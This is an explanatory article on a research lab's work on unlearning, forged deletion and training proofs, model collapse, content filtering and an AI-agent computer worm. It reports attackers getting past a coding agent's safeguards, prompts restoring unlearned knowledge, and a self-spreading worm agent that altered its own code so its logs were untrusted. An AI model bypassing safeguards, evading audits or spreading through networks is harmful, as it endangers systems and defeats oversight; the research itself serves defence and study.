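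The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each of the 20 models is trained on only about 64 photographs per class. Starting from a model trained on public data reduces the loss. When the researchers adapted an ImageNet model to CIFAR-100 with ten shards, accuracy fell by about 4 points, and top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels, fell by less than 1 point. However, SISA then offers no way to delete data used to train the starting model with less computation.

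SISA guarantees that the system after a deletion has the same probability distribution as one that never saw the record. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that this guarantee holds only for deletion requests that do not depend on the published models, and extended it to other requests by drawing the shards independently of one another. *Forget Unlearning* explains that if people delete their data in response to what a model reveals, the set of remaining records can carry information about the deleted ones, and even a fresh model trained on the remaining records can leak it. Researchers still build on SISA, for instance to remove whole classes at once in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026).

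### Forging a deletion

Bourtoule and colleagues assumed an honest developer. A dishonest one could keep the old model and claim to have removed the record's influence from it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an outsider cannot verify this claim by inspecting the model's parameters.

Each training step moves the model by the average gradient of a batch of examples. If single examples have gradients with mean μ and total variance σ², then the average g over b random examples satisfies

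Pr(‖g − μ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(bε²)

Large batches produce nearly the same training step even if they share no examples. To fake a deletion, the developer finds every step in the training record that used the deleted example and samples many batches that leave it out. The developer then writes into the record whichever batch comes closest to reproducing the original step, without changing the model.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small digit classifier. With batches of 1,000 images, the substitute step ended about 10⁻⁶ away from the real one. When they restricted the substitutes to a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

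This result undermines approximate unlearning, in which a developer edits the parameters directly to bring them close to those of a model retrained without the record. If training with or without the record can produce nearly identical parameters, the developer could meet that standard by doing nothing. Thudi and colleagues concluded that a developer can prove deletion only by letting an auditor check the procedure.

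Teodora Baluta and colleagues at the National University of Singapore disputed the forgeries in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). They asked whether a different batch could reproduce a step bit for bit, which requires the gradients of the examples swapped in to have exactly the same sum as those of the examples swapped out. Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, reports that a check on the last binary digits of the gradients ruled this out at all 55 checkpoints tested, on networks and data like those Thudi had used. Adding the same numbers in a different order caused differences of 10⁻¹⁴, which grew into visibly different models over five passes through the data.

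Baluta's proof applies to fixed-point arithmetic, but developers normally train with floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of addition. An honest auditor with different hardware will therefore also see small errors. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) considered requiring zero error unrealistic for this reason, and measured the ordinary noise instead. The errors from published forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets the tolerance carefully would catch them.

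In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved that data able to imitate a given gradient become vanishingly rare as the allowed error shrinks. Rarity alone does not stop a forger, who searches for such data deliberately, but the data would probably look unusual, and a statistical test could flag them. *zkUnlearner* (2025) presents a cryptographic proof of unlearning that includes defences against two published forging attacks.

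These replies make a forged training record much less convincing, but they do not make proof possible from the parameters alone, because the auditor still needs the whole record of the run. Baluta also notes that ruling out forgery in one run does not rule out a different run that ends at the same model.

### What should a language model forget?

Unlearning poses a further problem for language models because people often ask for it when they want to stop a model from producing something. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025), which Papernot wrote with a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars led by A. Feder Cooper, distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing its outputs. A developer may delete every document containing a dangerous recipe, yet the model may still produce it using what it learned about general chemistry. A filter may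 block the recipe while the model still contains it.

Ilia Shumailov, Papernot and others made a related argument in *UnUnlearning* (2024). Language models can learn from their prompts, so a user can restore removed knowledge by including it in the prompt. More capable models need less of this information. Even perfect unlearning therefore cannot guarantee that a model will not help with a forbidden task, and the developer still has to filter its inputs and outputs.

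A model's output also doesn't reliably show what was in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Ken Ziyu Liu, Papernot and colleagues examined a common rule that counts a text as training data if the dataset contains a long enough run of the same words. They trained a language model, removed the passages it could complete word for word, and trained it again from scratch. The new model could still complete many of them, often because near-duplicates or shorter overlapping fragments remained in the data. They also built datasets that taught a model to complete a chosen passage, even though the datasets did not contain that passage under the rule. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a text is absent from the data under this rule, even though the model can reproduce it.

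Andrei Muresanu, Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2025) that exact deletion is still possible for the smaller dataset a developer uses to adapt a language model. They put a few representative examples in the prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged. They chose the examples by grouping the data into clusters and rounding the cluster centres, so removing one record rarely changes the selection. Deletion therefore takes effectively the same time however large the dataset is, and the adapted model performed similarly to one with ordinary fine-tuning. But the longer prompt means every answer requires more computation, and the method cannot remove anything from the original training data.

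*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) uses an approximate method. A Gauss-Newton update calculates how far to move the parameters from the error's gradient and an estimate of its curvature. Such methods avoid retraining, but because of forging, closeness to a retrained model still does not prove deletion.

### Proof-of-learning

The training record in the forging attack follows a format that the lab had devised for a different dispute. If a thief copies a model's parameters and claims to have trained it, the real owner needs evidence. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the owner keep a log during training, with four kinds of entry:

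- the model's parameters at regular intervals
- which examples went into each batch
- a cryptographic signature of those examples, so that nobody can swap them later
- the learning rate and other settings

The owner encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it. The owner can also publish it with a date. The verifier first tests whether the starting parameters look random. If they came from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. Without these checks, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that its parameters were a lucky random start.

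The verifier then picks the largest changes between saved checkpoints in each pass through the data, re-runs the steps between them, and checks that the results match the log within a tolerance, because hardware adds noise. Honest training mostly changes the parameters in small steps, so a large jump is the most likely place to find a fake. Suppose training takes 100 passes of 1,000 steps, and the owner saves the parameters every 100 steps. Checking one interval per pass means repeating 10,000 of the 100,000 steps.

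Jia and colleagues argued that faking a training log would take at least as much computation as training the model. A thief has the final parameters and would have to work backwards to a random start, solving for the previous parameters at each step. Jia and colleagues showed that this takes at least as much computation as training forwards. But their analysis covered particular ways of cheating and could not rule out another that takes less.

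Within months, Rui Zhang and colleagues found a way to forge a proof-of-learning. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), they made up the intermediate checkpoints and then altered the training examples until each step appeared to lead from one checkpoint to the next. This uses the technique behind adversarial examples to manipulate a training step instead of a prediction, and it takes much less computation than honest training.

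Congyu Fang and other members of the lab then attacked their own group's scheme in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They found that some earlier attacks were hard to reproduce and that a verifier could stop the others by changing a few settings. They then built attacks that needed less computation and worked across settings. One uses steps so small that any error falls within the tolerance. Another includes a few genuine large updates for the verifier to pick for checking, and fakes the rest. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without solving open problems in the theory of how neural networks learn.

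A dated log can still help show who had a model first, and re-running steps can catch accidental faults when many machines share the training. But neither can prove that someone determined to cheat actually did the training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a robust and scalable proof-of-learning among the field's unsolved problems.

### Proving that a model is a copy

A thief can copy a model without obtaining its parameters by training another model on the original's answers to queries. This is called model extraction, and it works much like the substitute-model attack. The copy has different parameters and shares no training log with the original, but it may still carry traces of the owner's data.

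*Dataset Inference* (2021), by Pratyush Maini, Mohammad Yaghini and Papernot, describes a test of model ownership. The test relies on training examples lying farther than fresh ones from a model's decision boundaries, a difference that a copy of the model partly inherits. The label-only membership attack uses the same signal. The owner measures how far the suspect model's boundaries lie from private training examples and from fresh ones. If the suspect model returns only labels, the owner moves each example in random directions until the label changes.

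A statistical test then checks whether the training examples lie further from the boundary on average than chance would explain. One example provides very little evidence, but averaging over 50 independent ones cuts the random error by a factor of about seven. The researchers detected stolen models with more than 99% confidence while revealing as few as 50 private examples. They also proved, for a simple linear model, that membership inference gets weaker as the training set grows while dataset inference does not.

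That confidence figure depends on what an innocent model looks like. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022), Sebastian Szyller and colleagues found that the test could wrongly flag a model as stolen when its developer had independently used separate data from the same distribution. They also found that a thief could evade the test through adversarial training, though this reduced the model's accuracy somewhat. A positive result is therefore weak evidence in an ownership dispute, because it may mean only that two developers collected similar data.

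Maini, Hengrui Jia, Papernot and Adam Dziedzic adapted the idea to language models in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). They found that many membership inference attacks seemed to work only because the texts outside the training set were newer than those inside it or differed in some other way. Their method combines the scores from many such attacks and compares the suspect texts with unpublished texts from the same source, such as an author's drafts. On parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, it distinguished training text from held-out text with p-values below 0.1 and no false positives. However, a threshold of 0.1 is loose for an accusation, and many authors will have no comparable unpublished text.

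The lab also worked on making model theft harder to hide or carry out. In 2020, Jia and colleagues developed entangled watermarks, which train a model to use the same internal features for its real task and for a secret set of marked inputs, so that a copy of the model tends to inherit the watermark. Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) made users solve a computational puzzle before each answer, with harder puzzles for queries that reveal more. This multiplied the computation required of an attacker by up to 100 and that required of an ordinary user by up to about two.

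### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first commits to the training data and the model, which hides them from the auditor and prevents the developer from changing them. The developer then proves that the committed model came from running an agreed training program on the committed data. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) formally defines a kind of guarantee that proof-of-learning never had: a cheating developer with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of passing the check with a model that the program did not produce.

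Ali Shahin Shamsabadi, Papernot and colleagues applied this to DP-SGD in *Confidential-DPproof* (2024). The auditor contributes to the randomness in their protocol, so the developer cannot choose convenient noise values, and the proof shows that the developer followed DP-SGD at every step. The auditor can then certify the value of ε without seeing the data or the model.

Confidential-PROFITT, a 2023 paper by some of the same researchers, does the same for fairness in decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of simple questions. It covers two standard measures of fairness, demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions across groups) and equalized odds (equal error rates across groups). One aim is to prevent fairwashing, in which a company makes an unfair model look fair, for example by publishing a misleading explanation of its decisions.

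The proof covers only the data the developer committed to. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that Confidential-PROFITT assumes this is the real training data. A dishonest developer could forge a dataset on which the tree looks fair and commit to that. The paper suggests that the auditor could supply the data for the fairness check instead.

The other obstacle is computing time. According to *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), general-purpose proof systems could in theory handle any model but would take impractically long. Researchers have therefore designed proofs for particular cases. *FairProof* (2024) certifies fairness for small neural networks on tabular data, and *ZKBoost* (2026) covers training with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Both kinds of model are far smaller than a modern language model.

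Proofs about training also miss some abuses that appear only when a model is in use. In selective prediction, a model passes a case to a person when its confidence is too low, which is a sensible precaution in medicine or lending. But in *Confidential Guardian* (2025), Stephan Rabanser, Papernot and colleagues showed that a lender could train a model to report low confidence for applicants from a chosen group, even when it predicts their repayments correctly. The lender could then turn them away because the model was "uncertain", and an ordinary accuracy test would not detect this.

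Their defence checks calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model's confidence is 60% on a set of cases but it gets 95% of them right, somebody may have lowered its confidence artificially. The auditor runs this check on reference data, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the results come from the model the company committed to. The check will miss the false uncertainty unless the reference data includes enough people from the targeted group.

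## What has the lab found about generative models and AI agents?

Generative models produce text and images, and much of that output ends up online, where developers collect training data for later models. The best-known study of the possible consequences was led by Ilia Shumailov, who had led several earlier attacks with Ross Anderson's Cambridge group. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, described "model collapse", in which models lose diversity and accuracy as each generation trains on the output of earlier ones. Papernot was one of the six co-authors, and most of the others worked at British universities.

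### How rare cases disappear

In early collapse, a model loses the tails of its data, meaning the unusual cases. In late collapse, its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. Shumailov and colleagues traced this to three kinds of error that build up over the generations:

- Statistical error comes from training on a limited sample, which may miss rare cases. This is the main cause, and it would vanish with unlimited data.
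- Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true shape of the data. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks is wrong however much data there is.
- Approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from a bias in how gradient descent searches for parameters.

Statistical error alone can remove rare cases. Suppose one document in 100 is about a rare disease, and each new model trains on 100 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a topic that makes up a tenth of the documents, the chance is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. A model that perfectly reproduces a sample without the disease will never write about it, so the loss is permanent. Shumailov and colleagues showed that if this continues for long enough with no fresh data, every document will be about the same topic. In this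 example, the chance that this topic is the rare disease is 1%.

Numerical data loses its extremes in a similar way. Take a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), draw 100 values from it, fit a new curve to those values, and repeat. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It measures the spread around the sample's own average, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true average is, so it slightly underestimates the variance σ². With n values per generation,

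E[σ²ₖ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n) · E[σ²ₖ]

For n = 100, each generation multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 generations, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of it remains.

Correcting the underestimate does not prevent collapse. The theorem in the *Nature* paper uses unbiased estimates, which keep the expected variance constant, yet the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 because random errors multiply. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value, so the variance shrinks in a typical chain of models, while a few chains with very large variance keep the average up.

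The researchers also tested OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with only 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on a set of Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, and trained the next generation on those continuations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34.

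In one set of runs, later generations received none of the original text. Performance got worse, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" in the paper's words, though the models still did better than one with no fine-tuning. In the other set, each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, and the decline was minor.

Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, and also some that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with text about architecture. By the fifth generation, the continuation was about something available in more than 100 languages.

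The model was small, and the researchers fine-tuned it at each step because training from scratch would have cost too much. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so the output probably lost variety faster than it would have with random sampling.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

The proofs assume that each model trains only on the output of the one before it. (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed only a wrong symbol in the statement of this assumption.) But human writing stays on the web when a new model comes out. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, collapse no longer occurred.

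In the bell curve example, if each new batch of 100 values joins the pool instead of replacing it, generation k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100k²) instead of 0.99. The losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original.

The share of real data in such a pool still falls towards zero. It is 10% after nine synthetic batches the same size as the original, and 1% after 99. Some researchers had concluded from an earlier stability proof that real data must keep a fixed share. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replied in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the proof shows a fixed share is sufficient for stability, not that it is necessary.

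*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), from another group, gives the main counterargument. In a simplified mathematical model of training, mixing in synthetic data makes the result worse unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost zero. The harm is greater for larger models when the synthetic data differs substantially from the real data.

These findings are compatible because they are based on different standards. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors keep growing from one generation of models to the next. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixed dataset with an equally large one that is entirely real. A model's errors can level off and still be higher than they would have been with only real data. Which standard matters depends on whether a developer could get enough real data to replace the synthetic part.

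Adding data does not always prevent collapse either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, for maximum likelihood estimation under standard assumptions, accumulating data prevents collapse even as the fraction of real data approaches zero. It also constructs cases that break those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. These cases are artificial, so they show only that such collapse is possible.

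Research from 2026 supports both the reassurance and some of the worry. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models remained stable when 90% of each round's training data was fresh and real. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) restates the finding that models of any capacity inevitably lose variance when synthetic data fully replaces real data. It also cites an argument that languages with little written material could suffer earlier and more severely because they are in the tails of the data. However, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery afterwards is nearly impossible.

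Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, found that a developer who only counts how often a rare group appears in a model's output can overlook the group's decline. They trained six successive generators on small pictures of clothing and accessories. Each round mixed fresh real pictures with the previous model's output, some of which they had altered with random noise. After six rounds, the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, even though a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags. The noise had caused the classifier to label pictures of other items as bags, and had made the real bags look less typical. The main experiments used only 128 examples per round and added the noise deliberately, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models.

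Sierra Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot found that repeated training on synthetic data can also amplify bias against minority groups (*Fairness Feedback Loops*, 2024).

Taken together, this work does not support a general prediction that AI models will get worse as the web fills with their output. It gives much stronger support for keeping original data and checking rare groups separately. Even in the 2024 experiment, keeping a tenth of the original text prevented most of the damage.

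### A computer worm driven by a small model

Developers also try to control what people can do with a model, for example by filtering its answers. David Glukhov, Shumailov, Papernot and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter is guaranteed to block every output with a forbidden meaning. Like the lab's work on unlearning, this implies that developers cannot rely on one technique to control content. The researchers recommended treating content control as a security problem, in which developers assume a determined adversary and limit the harm a failure can do.

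Filters and usage limits also depend on a company running the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Many evaluations had treated the smaller open-weight models as too weak to matter much for cyberattacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption. Most of the team, including Papernot, worked in Toronto, with co-authors at Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow.

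A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which disrupted the UK's National Health Service in 2017, exploited a flaw that already had a patch months earlier, and installing the patch was enough to stop it. Guan and colleagues asked whether a worm could use a language model to work out a different attack for each machine, and whether it could keep spreading on computing power taken from its victims. They used an open-weight model from 2025 without further training. The model fits on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

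They released the worm in an isolated virtual network of 33 machines running Linux or Windows, including some that stood in for smart devices. They had given every machine at least one known weakness, such as an unpatched flaw, a default password or a bad configuration. Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days, with no human help.

| Average per run | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
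| Machines on which the worm gained elevated control | 23.1 of 33 (70%) |
| Machines to which it copied itself | 20.4 of 33 (62%) |
| Generations of copies | 5.1 (maximum 7) |

(The paper gives the second figure as 73.8% of the network, which is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 identified weaknesses.)

Individual attacks often failed. The worm identified the weakness in 82% of attempts but gained administrator control in only 44%. About two thirds of the exploitation failures were due to faulty attack code, even though the model had chosen a suitable approach. Once it had control of a machine, the worm copied itself successfully 88% of the time.

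Repeated attempts made up for many of these failures, because several copies could try the same machine at different times. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 82% of the time. Real machines vary in difficulty, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a model that fails more than half the time can still take over most of a network.

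The researchers also tested three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). It had access to published information about these flaws, including instructions for exploiting them, so the test did not measure whether it could discover new ones. An organisation that takes weeks to install a patch could be exposed in the meantime to an attack that needs only the public announcement.

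The agent sometimes changed its own code after an attack or copying attempt failed, so Guan and colleagues did not trust its logs. They checked each machine separately to confirm that the worm was there. They also enforced the network's isolation from outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not alter the controls.

The test network was much easier to attack than a well-run company's. Every machine could reach every other, whereas many organisations divide their networks into segments to contain intruders. The network had no antivirus software, active firewall or system for detecting attacks. The worm used no previously unknown flaws and did not try to hide. It took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. That would give defenders far more time than a traditional worm does, although faster hardware and more efficient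 models would shorten that time.

The main runs did not test whether the worm could install its own model on captured machines, which is part of the self-sufficiency claim. The researchers instead supplied the model from a shared pool of GPUs so that they could run many networks at once. They tested installation separately, and it worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. They acknowledged that an attacker who starts with one suitable machine may therefore need more time to spread the worm than the main runs suggest. The study is strong evidence that a small model can carry out every stage of such an attack, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how far the worm would spread in a defended network.

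### Publishing with details withheld

The team published the results in June 2026 but withheld the model's name and much of the agent's design. Before publishing, they consulted the university and informed several Canadian government bodies. They do not plan to release the code publicly but are working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request access.

Guan and colleagues argue in their public explanation of the project that keeping the findings secret would have been unethical. They say that criminals and governments are probably doing similar work and that defenders need time to prepare. They also wanted to correct a policy debate that had focused on the largest models. Their paper recommends faster patching, segmented networks and authentication for every access request. It also lists signs of the prototype's activity that monitoring software could look for, though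 a future attacker could remove them.

Publication also has drawbacks, some of which the researchers acknowledge. Their methods could help someone build malware, and even with details withheld, attackers learn the most useful fact, that a small, free model is good enough. Redaction also makes the result harder to check. The team plans to release the test network, which will let others judge how difficult it was, but they cannot repeat the experiment without the agent. Until vetted access is available, outsiders must largely trust the reported success rates, which is awkward for a lab that has spent years looking for ways to replace trust in developers with evidence.

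The study also offers defenders less specific help than the word "countermeasures" suggests, since most of the defences it recommends were already standard advice. It mainly makes that advice more urgent, particularly for organisations that had assumed nobody would bother to attack them, because each additional target costs the attacker almost nothing if the worm runs on its victims' computers.

Attackers had used an AI agent on a large scale before the worm study. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers got around the safeguards of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent carried out 80–90% of the operations, and people had to step in at only four to six critical decisions per campaign. That case involved a commercial model, so it is weak evidence of what small open-weight models can do. Guan and colleagues also note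 that most real attacks exploit published flaws, unpatched systems and bad configurations, the same kinds of weakness that their worm used. In that respect, the threat is less new than the paper's phrase "fundamentally new" suggests.

### Papernot's case for independent testing

In a September 2026 University of Toronto interview, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*, Papernot said that AI is mainly exposing how weak existing security already is. Many systems are safe only because attacking them isn't worth the effort, and AI reduces that effort. He thought it would be easier to invest in basic measures, such as stronger authentication, than to wait for a sophisticated AI defence.

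He also argued that universities should test powerful models for cybersecurity threats before companies release them. He said independent evaluation would be needed because cryptographic proofs still take too much computation to use at scale. In the engineering faculty's version of the interview, he said that universities already work under ethical and security rules, can test models in contained environments, and publish what they find. He said companies would gain credibility, and governments could use the results without appearing to interfere.

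Testing before release is especially important for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall one after people have downloaded it. Guan and colleagues attributed much of their success in the worm study to the software around the model, and concluded that evaluators should test models together with the tools an attacker might add. Testing the model alone could miss the danger, but testing it with tools is difficult because no test can cover every tool that someone might build later.

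The CleverHans Lab has received funding from several large technology companies, and Papernot works part-time at Google DeepMind. These ties give researchers access and expertise, but to stay independent, a testing body would have to disclose them and keep people from evaluating their own employers' models.

Papernot also has a formal role in Canadian AI safety policy through the research program he co-directs at CIFAR. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, led by a federal department, uses this program to fund Canadian and international researchers who study AI safety. The institute runs government-directed projects separately, including joint tests of AI systems with other countries.
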